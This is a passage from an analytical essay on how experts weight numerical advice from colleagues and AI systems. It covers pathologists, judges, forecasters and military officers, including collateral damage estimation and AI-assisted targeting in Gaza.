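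Mandel and colleagues did not test anchoring, but their figures allow a useful comparison. An analyst who ignored all 12 characteristics and simply repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have missed by

(3 + 5 + 16 + 14) / 4 = 9.5 percentage points

The 50 analysts' estimates were off by 23 on average. They would have cut that error by more than half if they had stuck to the first numbers they read, so teaching them to distrust first numbers in general could have made their estimates worse.

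Statistical correction worked much better than the analytic method. The analysts' four probabilities often totaled well over 100%. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's answers to total 100% and then averaged all 50 analysts, the error fell from 23 points to 9. Random answers improved by a similar amount because averaging pulls them toward 25%, so most of the gain did not come from pooling the analysts' knowledge. However, averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes by likelihood more accurately, which it could not do for random answers.

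### From a colleague's number to a machine's

The experiments with Israeli analysts show that professional training does not make people immune to anchors. They are weaker evidence about experts working on their own subject, because Yoffe and Matania chose unfamiliar subjects to keep prior knowledge out of the results. Yoffe and Matania acknowledge that a specialist who knew how many troops normally hold a border of that length might respond differently. Such a specialist would also have a better estimate of her own, and so less reason to move toward the anchor.

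The anchors in these studies came from colleagues, predecessors, an agent and the wording of a question, never from a machine. An analyst can assume that colleagues read the reports much as she did, and she may agree with them partly to avoid an argument. She has no such reason to agree with software, unless perhaps her commander chose it. The software's number could deserve more weight than a colleague's if it draws on thousands of past battles she has never studied, and perhaps less if it only processes the reports she has just read. The index of 0.8 for colleagues' estimates therefore cannot be used to predict the index for machine estimates, even among the same analysts.

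## Pathologists, judges and credit analysts given a number

Researchers can most easily test whether experts resist a supplied number in their own field when there is a correct answer to compare with the final estimate.

### Pathologists and tumor cells

Before a laboratory analyzes a tumor's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the tissue sample are tumor cells. If the true share is too low (below 25% for direct DNA sequencing), the test can miss a mutation. Counting the cells would be more accurate but take too long, so pathologists estimate by eye, and they often disagree.

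In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience. They first estimated the percentage in 20 images without help. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In each round they worked against a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The program, a working cell detector, was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

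The experts first recorded their own estimates, then saw the program's number before answering in a second round. To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues modeled each second-round answer as a weighted sum of the expert's first estimate and the program's number. Across all the images, the weight was 0.55 for the first estimate and 0.44 for the program's number.

| Condition | Average error alone (percentage points) | Average error with the program | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on the program's number |
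|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

They measured automation bias separately by counting the cases in which an expert was first on the correct side of the 25% threshold and then followed the program to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In 29 others, an expert followed the program from the wrong side to the correct one. The difference between 38 and 29 could be due to chance.

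Collins's objection applies to those 38 cases, because a pathologist who gives the program the weight it deserves will still sometimes follow it to a wrong answer. The 7% is also a share of all assessments, including those in which the program was right and so could not have misled anyone.

The program's number was informative, and the experts would probably have done worse if they had ignored it. Their average error fell by about 2.4 points in the second round, although some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again. The weight of 0.44 is also close to 0.5, the appropriate weight for independent advice that is as accurate as one's own estimate.

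### How much of the 0.44 is influence

People often give different estimates of the same thing on different days. Suppose 40% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, and a pathologist estimates 30% in the first round and 41% two weeks later. If the program's number is 42%, she appears to have moved almost all the way to it, even if she never looked at it.

This means that the calculation can assign weight to a number that nobody saw. Let v be the part of the variance in an expert's errors that changes from one round to the next, b the part that stays the same, and m the variance of the program's errors. If the images differ widely and the errors are independent, a hidden number would receive a weight of

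v / (v + b + m)

If the program is as accurate as the expert, and half of her error variance changes between rounds, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.25. The program's real influence behind a measured weight of 0.44 would then be

(0.44 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.25

These inputs are only illustrative. The experiment had no control group that judged the images twice without the program, which would have shown how large the correction should be.

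The same problem affects the result for time pressure. The experts were less accurate when hurried, so their first estimates probably varied more from round to round. That would raise the measured weight even if they trusted the program no more than before.

It also affects a comparison of good and bad advice. The weight was 0.74 when the program was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts partly recognized bad advice but could not disregard it completely. But the cases where the program was closer include many of the experts' worst first estimates. A second look would tend to bring those estimates closer to the truth, and therefore closer to the program's number, even without its help.

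### Haste and experience

Other evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which hurried people relied more on automation and another in which they relied less. The river-length experiments described earlier found no effect of haste. The metastudy found that mental load increased anchoring, but *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a 2024 replication in which load made no difference. In the pathology experiment, experts followed the program to the wrong side of the threshold 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Their average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to establish much.

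More experienced pathologists relied less on the program. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the program) to 1 (adopting its number), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or 0.18 between those with under 5 years and those with over 15. Only two participants were in the lowest band. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the program slightly less, though this result was borderline statistically significant.

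Confidence in the second round had the opposite association, as reliance rose by 0.08 for each point on a five-point scale. Confidence may have led experts to follow the program, or agreeing with it may have made them more confident. The study did not test whether reliance differed by professional role, and could hardly have done so with 25 pathologists among its 28 participants.

Experienced pathologists may have had better estimates of their own, but Rosbach and colleagues raise the possibility that some were simply more confident, in which case they made too little use of good advice. The same doubt applies to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI investment advice. Its 88 participants who called themselves advanced or expert investors moved less toward the AI than the 152 who called themselves beginners or intermediate. These self-ratings may reflect confidence as much as skill.

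### Thirty companies in two months

The pathologists used their program in a single round, but a staff officer may use the same software for months. Lee, Woo and colleagues studied repeated use in two experiments on corporate credit ratings, reported in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* The 257 participants were MBA and senior business students in South Korea, so the results show how novices learn but are weak evidence about professional credit analysts.

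Each student rated 30 unnamed companies on a scale from 1 (best) to 20, in three sessions of ten over about two months. After giving each rating, the student saw the AI's and could change her own only by answering yes when asked whether she accepted the advice. In the second experiment, students also saw the company's rating from the previous year before they began. At the end of each session they learned how well they had done overall, but not which ratings were right.

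The AI was more accurate than the students, yet they accepted its advice in only about a third of cases. Among those who accepted it, students who moved further toward the AI's rating were more accurate. The anchor that hurt accuracy here was the student's own first rating. Students were more likely to accept the advice when the AI's rating was further from their own, but they then moved a smaller share of the distance toward it.

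The correct answers were a Korean credit information company's ratings, and the researchers had trained the AI on that company's data. The AI's advantage may therefore have come partly from having learned how this company rates firms.

Lee and colleagues also overstate the AI's precision. Its typical error was 2.5 grades, and they write that when it recommended 15, there was a 99% probability that the true rating was between about 12.5 and 17.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that range covers only about 68% of cases, and a 99% range would run from about 8.5 to past the end of the scale. A user who believed the narrower range would give the AI far too much weight.

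The students became more accurate with practice. The statistical model has a term for each later session and another for each company rated. If the session terms compare the second and third sessions with the first, which their order suggests but Lee and colleagues do not state, accuracy at the same point in the third session was higher by

1.77 − (20 × 0.0276) ≈ 1.2 grades

By the same method, students became about 10 percentage points more likely to accept advice that was equally far from their own rating. The weight they gave accepted advice did not change consistently. It rose by about 0.07 in the first experiment and 0.02 in the second, but fell by 0.08 in the model that combined the two.

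The students' first ratings also moved closer to the AI's, by about one grade in the first experiment and two in the second. They seem to have improved more at rating companies than at using advice. But about half of them used a version of the AI that also learned from users' first ratings, so some of the convergence may have come from the AI's ratings moving toward theirs.

In the combined data, accuracy fell slightly within each session and improved between sessions. Students may have learned from the session results, but the breaks of at least five days also gave them time to think about the task.

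### Judges, dice and listing prices

The strongest evidence that expertise doesn't protect people from anchoring comes from experiments on German legal professionals. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, tested them with numbers that carried no information. According to Englich's description of the experiments in *Blind or Biased?* (2006), judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too high, too low or right, then chose a sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave higher sentences.

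In another experiment, junior lawyers threw dice to set the demand, and the researchers had loaded the dice to give one of the same two numbers. Although 79% of the lawyers said the result was irrelevant to their decision, those who rolled the higher number again gave higher sentences.

As with the wheel of fortune, the participants should have ignored the number, although no correct sentence exists to show which group came closer.

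Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, give the size of the effect in an earlier experiment, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered 12 months. This corresponds to an anchoring index of about

8 / (34 − 12) ≈ 0.36

which is the same as for the wheel. Across these studies, experienced judges were more certain of their sentences than junior lawyers but just as susceptible to the anchor.

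Despite their long experience, the judges had no precise estimate of their own to rely on. Englich reports that experienced judges who read the same shoplifting file chose anything from acquittal to 15 months in prison.

Later work limits how far these findings apply. In *Combined Anchoring* (2021), Imhoff and Nickolaus object that real judges do not have to declare whether a random number is too high or too low before passing sentence. Without that step, the effect can disappear, as Englich herself found in 2005. *Combined Anchoring* also cites a 2015 study by Andreas Glöckner and Englich in which relevant anchors had an effect but clearly irrelevant ones did not.

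Their own preregistered experiment left out the comparison question. They gave 475 law students a detailed manslaughter file with sentencing demands from the prosecution and the defense, and varied which demand came first.

| Prosecution demand (months) | Defense demand (months) | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defense first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
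| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Both demands affected the sentences, and the order of the demands made no significant difference. Raising the prosecution's demand by 48 months added about 14 months to the average sentence, and lowering the defense's by 48 months reduced it by about 18. Sentences also varied more when the two demands were farther apart, which suggests that some students followed the prosecution and others the defense.

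These anchors were relevant, and Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge that a judge could rationally treat them as other legal experts' opinions. The experiment therefore shows that the demands influenced the students, but not whether the students would have done better by ignoring them.

The best-known experiment on experts who anchor in their own field, reported by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale in 1987, has a similar limitation. They found that estate agents' valuations of a house shifted with its listing price. Sellers usually know something about their house and the local market, so an agent who ignored listing prices in everyday work would probably value houses less accurately. In the experiment, however, the researchers had altered the price, so relying on it misled the agents. *What have I just done?*, a study of anchoring and self-knowledge, lists these agents with judges and doctors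 as experts whose knowledge did not prevent anchoring. It also cites a 2008 experiment by Englich in which people who knew more about German cars were no less anchored when estimating the cars' prices.

### Learning what a number is worth

A pathologist who doubts the program can have someone count the cells in many images in a week. She can then learn how large the program's errors usually are, and how large her own are. A commander may use a casualty projection only a few times in a war, possibly against a different enemy each time. Actual casualties can also be a poor test of the projection if she changed her plan because of it, as American commanders may have done before the ground war in 1991.

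The number of cases makes a large difference. If a program's errors are normally distributed around zero, the uncertainty in its typical error after n independent cases is about 1 / √(2n) of that error. Suppose the commander at the river crossing and her software both have a typical error of 300 casualties, so the warranted weight is 0.5. The table shows the weights she would calculate if her estimate of the software's error were too high or too low by that uncertainty.

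| Past cases with known results | Uncertainty in the software's typical error | Weight she might calculate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 0.33 to 0.74 |
| 30 | 13% | 0.44 to 0.57 |

Even 30 cases would help only if she learned the result of each one separately. The business students rated 30 companies but received only one score per session, so they could not tell from it when they had been wrong to reject the AI.

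Exercises could give officers many more cases and faster feedback. But they produce no real combat casualties, so the "correct" casualty figure often comes from another model. Officers would then learn how closely their software agrees with that model, and both may make the same mistakes about combat.

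## Forecasters shown machine probabilities for world events

Forecasts of world events can be scored against what happens, so no second model is needed to supply the correct answer. In 2017 IARPA, the agency that had funded the training games, began the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether people working with statistical models could forecast such events better than people alone. A team led by the University of Southern California built a website for it called SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events). The university's own account, *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (Mesch, 2020), says that the site's non-expert users answered questions such as whether any G7 country would attack Syria before December 2018.

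SAGE's designers wanted users to anchor on the model's forecast. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes that forecast as an objective benchmark that would reduce noise and wild guesses. The designers left users free to ignore it because averaging a crowd's forecasts works best when its members contribute different information.

### The 2019 trial

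From April to November 2019, participants answered 398 forecasting questions. Each question had two to five possible answers, and participants used sliders to divide 100% among them. The researchers randomly assigned 547 people to three groups. The first group saw historical data, such as a chart of past oil prices. The second saw the data and a statistical forecast, and the third could also adjust the model behind the forecast. The forecast came from ARIMA, a standard method that projects a series of numbers from its own past values. Charts and forecasts were available for only 177 questions. A separate evaluation team ran a control group of 538 people on another website, without charts or models.

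SAGE displayed the model's forecast above the sliders, so the design was number-first, at least for a participant's first answer to a question. Participants had to make at least five forecasts a week, three of which were supposed to be updates. When updating, they had their own earlier answer to consider as well as the model's.

The competition measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. If a participant gives 70% to the answer that turns out to be right and 30% to the other, the score is

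(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and an even split between two answers scores 0.5. SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065 and the best control method scored 0.3398, so SAGE's error was about 10% lower. Both scores are for forecasts that combine many people's answers.

### Where the gain came from

SAGE's best method also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. The difference of 0.0333 therefore does not measure how much people gained from seeing the model. Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the results to see what each part of the system had contributed.

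| Forecasts combined with SAGE's formula | Improvement on the best control score | Share of the full difference |
|---|---|---|
| Control group only | 0.010 | 31% |
| Control group and SAGE participants | 0.032 | 97% |
| Both groups and the machine forecasts | 0.0333 | 100% |

Almost a third of the gain came from a better way of averaging the control group's answers. Another two-thirds came from adding the 547 SAGE participants, but 190 of them saw only historical data, and a larger crowd might have helped even if nobody in it had seen a model's forecasts.

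On the questions covered by the team's strongest model, the combined forecast of people who could see a model's forecast was 6% more accurate than that of people who could not. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of showing people the forecasts. Adding the model's forecasts to the average afterwards improved accuracy by another 2% to 3%. Showing people the forecasts may therefore have helped about twice as much as averaging them in, but neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

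On questions with a suitable data series, the best method gave a machine forecast the weight of eight average forecasters. The machine would therefore get 25% of the total weight (8 of 32) alongside 24 average forecasters, and 67% (8 of 12) alongside four. When the researchers removed participants at random, the combined forecast lost much less accuracy if it included the machine forecasts. A military staff with few people to ask could benefit in the same way.

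The results for individuals were less encouraging. The table shows standardized Brier scores, where 0 is the average for a question and lower scores are better.

| What participants saw | Participants | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data or model (control) | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Historical data | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Data and a forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
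| Data and adjustable models | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best mean and median scores, but it used a different website, so the groups are not strictly comparable. The groups with models did better only at the 25th percentile, the boundary of the best quarter of scores. That gap was wider on questions with charts, where the group that saw a fixed forecast scored −0.618 and the control group −0.545. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that seeing model forecasts helps skilled forecasters but not average ones.

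This conclusion may be too strong. The standard deviation within each group was close to 1, which suggests that the scores are for single questions, because people's averages over many questions would vary much less. If so, the best quarter is a set of good forecasts, some of which may have come from people who do not forecast well overall.

The adjustable models were meant to test the finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people rely more on an algorithm they can adjust. Participants given these models seldom used the controls and did not do well on the questions with charts.

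### How much weight the forecasts received

In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) estimated how much the model influenced unpaid volunteers in an earlier SAGE season. They compared a group that saw only historical charts with a group that also saw the ARIMA forecast. Nobody recorded what the second group would have forecast without the model, so the researchers used the first group's forecasts as a substitute. On average, people gave the model a weight of only 0.14.

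Even so, seeing the model's forecast could keep people from improving their estimates. One question asked for the exchange rate of the South Korean won on 29 June 2018. As the date approached, people who could not see the model's forecast moved toward the correct answer, while those who could see it stayed closer to that forecast.

Abeliuk and colleagues measured skill on 126 separate questions, which avoids the problem with the 2019 scores. When the model did not support the group's existing view, the more accurate half of the forecasters gave it a weight of about 0.15 and the less accurate half about 0.07. The more accurate half were also better at recognizing when the model would help. Both halves gave the model more weight when its most probable answer was the one people already preferred and it gave that answer a higher probability than they did.

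The researchers call this confirmation bias and find that it affected the weights more than anchoring did. Some of this behavior may have been reasonable. If a forecaster and a model have independent evidence and both estimate a 70% chance of an attack, the combined evidence supports a probability above 70%. A forecaster who reasons this way will readily move toward a more confident model, and a method that assumes simple averaging will record that movement as extra weight on the model's estimate.

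Abeliuk and colleagues judge that heavy reliance on one's own view was desirable on their platform, although a weight of 0.14 looks far too low for a model about as accurate as its users, which would warrant 0.5. In their simulations, extra trust in the poor forecasts did more harm than extra trust in the good ones did good. If they are right, helping users tell which forecasts to trust mattered more than encouraging them to trust the model in general. The 2019 results also suggest this, because the simple models beat the average human forecast on the questions they covered but made a few very bad forecasts, mostly because of faulty data.

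### A good assistant and a bad one

SAGE's participants saw a number on a chart and could not ask the model to explain it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people a language model to talk to. In November 2023 they recruited 1,152 people online, of whom 991 remained in the analysis, and asked them to forecast six numbers that would be known at the end of December.

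Two groups used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models. One group's assistant was prompted to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The other group's assistant was prompted to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, the frequency of similar past events. The control group used an older, weaker model that was prompted not to forecast. Participants had to send at least one message but could then ignore their assistant.

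The researchers also asked both assistants each question directly. The table compares the errors in these answers with the participants' average errors, in units of the control group's standard deviation.

| Quantity to forecast | Good assistant's error | Poor assistant's error | Control group | Group with good assistant | Group with poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
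| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Rubles per US dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Participants with the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those with the poor one had an average error 28% lower, which was not a significant difference. The bitcoin question strongly affected this result. Many participants seem to have confused the network's computing rate with the price of a bitcoin, and answered far too low. Users of the poor assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The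 published version of the study (2025) gives the same figures. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so the good assistant's advantage needs another test.

Surprisingly, the low-quality assistant still helped. When the researchers asked it directly, its estimate of the number of migrants was nearly six times the true figure, yet its users did about as well as the control group. They may have rejected its number or received a different one in conversation. A bad estimate can also help someone who has no idea whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions. Participants recorded no estimate beforehand, so their weight of advice is unknown.

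The poor assistant did more damage to the group's combined judgment. Schoenegger and colleagues took the median answer in each group, which normally cancels many individual errors. Without the bitcoin question, the average error of these medians was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one, even though individuals with the poor assistant were more accurate than individuals in the control group. One would expect this if the assistant reduced wild guesses but pushed many people in the same wrong direction. With all six questions included, however, the group with the poor assistant had the most accurate median, so this evidence is also tentative.

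Skilled and unskilled participants gained about equally, unlike in SAGE. But the researchers judged skill from only three short questions, so they could easily have missed a difference. The experiment also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much either assistant would improve on a person's unaided forecasts.

### Whether people use the advice they say they prefer

Asking officers whether they trust forecasting software may be a poor way to predict how they will use it. In two studies of geopolitical forecasting, reported in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), people said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second study, they preferred a combination of the two on any subject. These preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them. The distance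 between the advice and their first forecast mattered more, as did the adviser's confidence relative to their own.

Officers might follow a confident projection close to their own view and reject one that surprises them, whether they say they distrust algorithms or praise the software.

*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarizes three earlier studies in which people revised their forecasts only about half the time after receiving advice, although the advice would have improved accuracy on average. Whether the advice was labeled human, algorithmic or both made little difference. But it always came from the combined judgments of a crowd, so the studies cannot show how people would treat an algorithm that forecasts differently from a crowd.

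In these studies, people received advice without asking for it. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants first had to choose an adviser. They tended to choose the combined human–algorithm source but revised their forecasts no differently after consulting it. Having it available did not improve accuracy. When advice carried a cost, participants asked for it more selectively and gained more from it. A decision-support system that shows its number only on request might have a similar effect, though the experiments did not test that with commanders.

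Professional experience may reduce the use of good advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. SAGE's more accurate volunteers relied more on the model than the others did. These findings are compatible because experience is not the same as measured accuracy. Many officers have professional experience but no record of how accurate their forecasts are.

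### More accurate machines deserve more weight

Machine forecasts have improved greatly since these experiments. A 2023 study cited by Schoenegger and colleagues found that GPT-4, working alone in a forecasting tournament, did not significantly outperform a forecast of 50% on every question. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reported that its system had matched superforecasters.

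In the system, built at a laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater, several language-model agents search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervising agent looks for disagreements, searches again and produces a combined probability. A statistical correction then moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to it.

The main test used 498 forecasting questions from ForecastBench, a public question set. Brier scores here run from 0 to 1, half the range SAGE used. The system scored 0.1076, the median superforecaster answer 0.1110 and the median answer from the public 0.1451. The difference between the system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant.

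To turn these scores into a warranted weight, one has to allow for chance. Someone who knew that an event had exactly a 70% probability would still average 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on questions like it. Let N be this unavoidable part of the average score, Bh the human score and Bm the machine score. The earlier formula for the warranted weight, which assumes independent errors, becomes

w* = (Bh − N) / [(Bh − N) + (Bm − N)]

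Nobody knows N for these questions. The table assumes that it is 0.08.

| Machine forecaster | Brier score | Warranted weight against the public's median | Warranted weight against the superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system on ForecastBench | 0.133 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.1221 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

A member of the public who gave each system a weight of 0.55 would have given the right weight to the first and too little to the third. People who learn how far to trust software from an early version could easily make this mistake. The weights depend on N. The right weight for the AIA Forecaster against the public's median would be 0.57 if N were 0 and 0.86 if N were 0.10. A single person is usually less accurate than a group's median, so they should give the machine even more weight. But if several machines share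 errors, their agreement should be given less weight than it seems to merit.

Alur and colleagues tested their own system, mostly on past events, so its searches could reveal the outcomes. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained such information. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price 0.1106 (lower is better). Averaging the two still beat the price alone, so the system's forecasts deserved some weight even though they were less accurate. All these tests used language models from 2025 or earlier, and current systems may well be more accurate.

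### Which military questions resemble tournament questions

Tournament questions have a deadline and a public source that settles the answer. Some military questions do too. For example, SAGE users forecast whether North Korea would test a missile before July 2019, which an intelligence staff might also ask. A method such as ARIMA suits a division's weekly fuel consumption, which is not a world event but has a long record and a quick result.

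Other questions fit only partly. SAGE included questions about battle deaths, but technical faults in its data processing made some of its conflict counts inaccurate. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock call geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain", because much of the evidence is hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable. The planners of 1945 also had difficulty identifying comparable events when they chose between Luzon and Okinawa.

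Secrecy would probably make machine forecasts less accurate. Alur and colleagues tested a language model with and without news searches and market prices on the ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets. It scored 0.075 with both, 0.085 with searches alone and 0.116 with neither, where lower is better. The public's median answer scored 0.1035 on the same questions, so a model with neither source would deserve less than half the weight when combined with that median. A secret river crossing would have no news coverage or prediction market, though a military system might search intelligence reports instead. The enemy may also be trying to mislead whoever reads those reports.

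The casualty projection for the crossing is especially unlike a tournament question because the commander can change the plan it assumes. But she could ask separately how high the river will be on Friday, or whether a particular bridge will still be standing. A model with a good record on river levels could deserve most of the weight in her estimate of the river's height but very little in her estimate of casualties.

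## Strike decisions with algorithmic advice

The projection at the river crossing concerned the commander's own troops. Commanders who approve air strikes already receive a comparable estimate of how many civilians a strike will kill or injure. Their staffs produce it through a procedure called collateral damage estimation, usually with software that draws a weapon's hazard area over an image of the target.

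### From a hazard area to an approval

An unclassified instruction that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2012 divides the American method into five levels. Analysts first confirm that the target is a valid one and look for homes, schools and other civilian buildings nearby. They then check whether any of these buildings lie within the hazard area of a general class of weapon, such as guided bombs. At the third level they repeat the check for a particular bomb. At the fourth they see whether a different fuze or direction of attack would spare the buildings. They stop as soon as no civilian building remains in the hazard area, so many strikes never receive a casualty figure. Only at the fifth level do analysts estimate casualties. In simplified form, the calculation is

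floor area × people per unit of area at that hour × share of them the weapon will kill or injure

Suppose a building near the target has 600 square meters of floor space and holds two people per 100 square meters by day and five at night. If the bomb would harm half of them, the estimate is 6 × 2 × 0.5 = 6 casualties by day and 6 × 5 × 0.5 = 15 at night. The software can calculate the blast precisely, but the accuracy of the estimate still depends on a guess about how many people are indoors.

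The commander then compares the estimate with a threshold. She can approve the strike herself if the estimate is below it; otherwise, her staff must change the weapon or the timing, or ask a higher authority. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, The New York Times reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved all of them. The threshold changed who made the decision, though planners may have dropped or redesigned other strikes before they reached him.

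A threshold can also bias the estimates. Planners who want a strike have more reason to recheck an estimate of 31 than one of 29. If they correct only the errors that make estimates too high, the final estimates will tend to be too low.

There is little public evidence on how accurate collateral damage estimates are. The American military does not regularly publish them beside the deaths that investigators later count, so outsiders cannot calculate a typical error. The estimates also cover only bystanders, so they would not count a civilian whom analysts had wrongly identified as the target. In August 2021, analysts mistook an aid worker in Kabul for an attacker, and the resulting American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

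### Estimates and ceilings in Gaza

The Israeli military and the officers who spoke to journalists give different accounts of strikes in Gaza since October 2023. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports the military's public position that its data tools do not order strikes or select targets autonomously. The military says analysts must investigate each suggestion independently and an authorized officer must approve it. It describes Lavender, which critics call a target generator, as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, it also attributes targeting decisions to trained people.

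Two outside accounts broadly support the military's description of the procedure. Tal Mimran, a legal expert who has taken part in such deliberations, told SIGNAL Media that a team weighs the intelligence, the risks, the military gain and the legality of an attack. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says that the military anticipates the casualties of every strike and that its lawyers must approve every target.

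In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers, two of whom alleged that early in the war the rules permitted attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* quotes Israeli officials who, speaking anonymously to the New York Times, acknowledged hitting targets that they would not previously have considered worth the risk to civilians. A paper from the Open University of Israel, described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة إسرائيلية*, claims that approved strikes put dozens of civilians at risk to kill low- and middle-ranking militants, and hundreds to kill commanders.

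None of this shows whether the estimates were accurate. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that, according to Israeli military data, five out of six Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians. That ratio could result from accurate estimates and high ceilings, from estimates that were too low, or from wrongly identified targets. An investigator would need the estimate for each strike and a count of the dead to distinguish these causes.

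A ceiling on each strike also puts no limit on the total. A thousand strikes, each estimated to kill five people, would all pass a ceiling of 15 and together be expected to kill 5,000. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that in May 2021 a machine produced 100 targets in one day, whereas analysts had once produced 50 in a year. The Open University paper calculates that if software cut the rate of misidentification by 90% but produced 300 times as many targets, misidentifications would rise thirtyfold. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

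### Cadets and aircraft at West Point

Simpler decisions make it easier to test whether officers defer to software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still undergoing tests, and could keep or change their answer.

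The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers AI recommendations in the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues count switching to a wrong recommendation as automation bias and not switching to a right one as algorithm aversion. The percentages in the third and fifth rows below are recalculated assuming that half of the recommendations were wrong, as the random assignment implies.

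| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with right advice | 89% | 90% |

The published rates of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. The recalculated rates are close to the estimates from the study's own statistical model, which are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. On either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI.

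The evidence for aversion is much weaker than the published 44.4% suggests. That figure seems to count cadets as rejecting advice even when their first answer was right and the AI agreed, so they had nothing to change. If it excluded these cases, cadets' first answers would have to be wrong in at least 89% of the easier rounds with correct advice, yet they were right 77% of the time in the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

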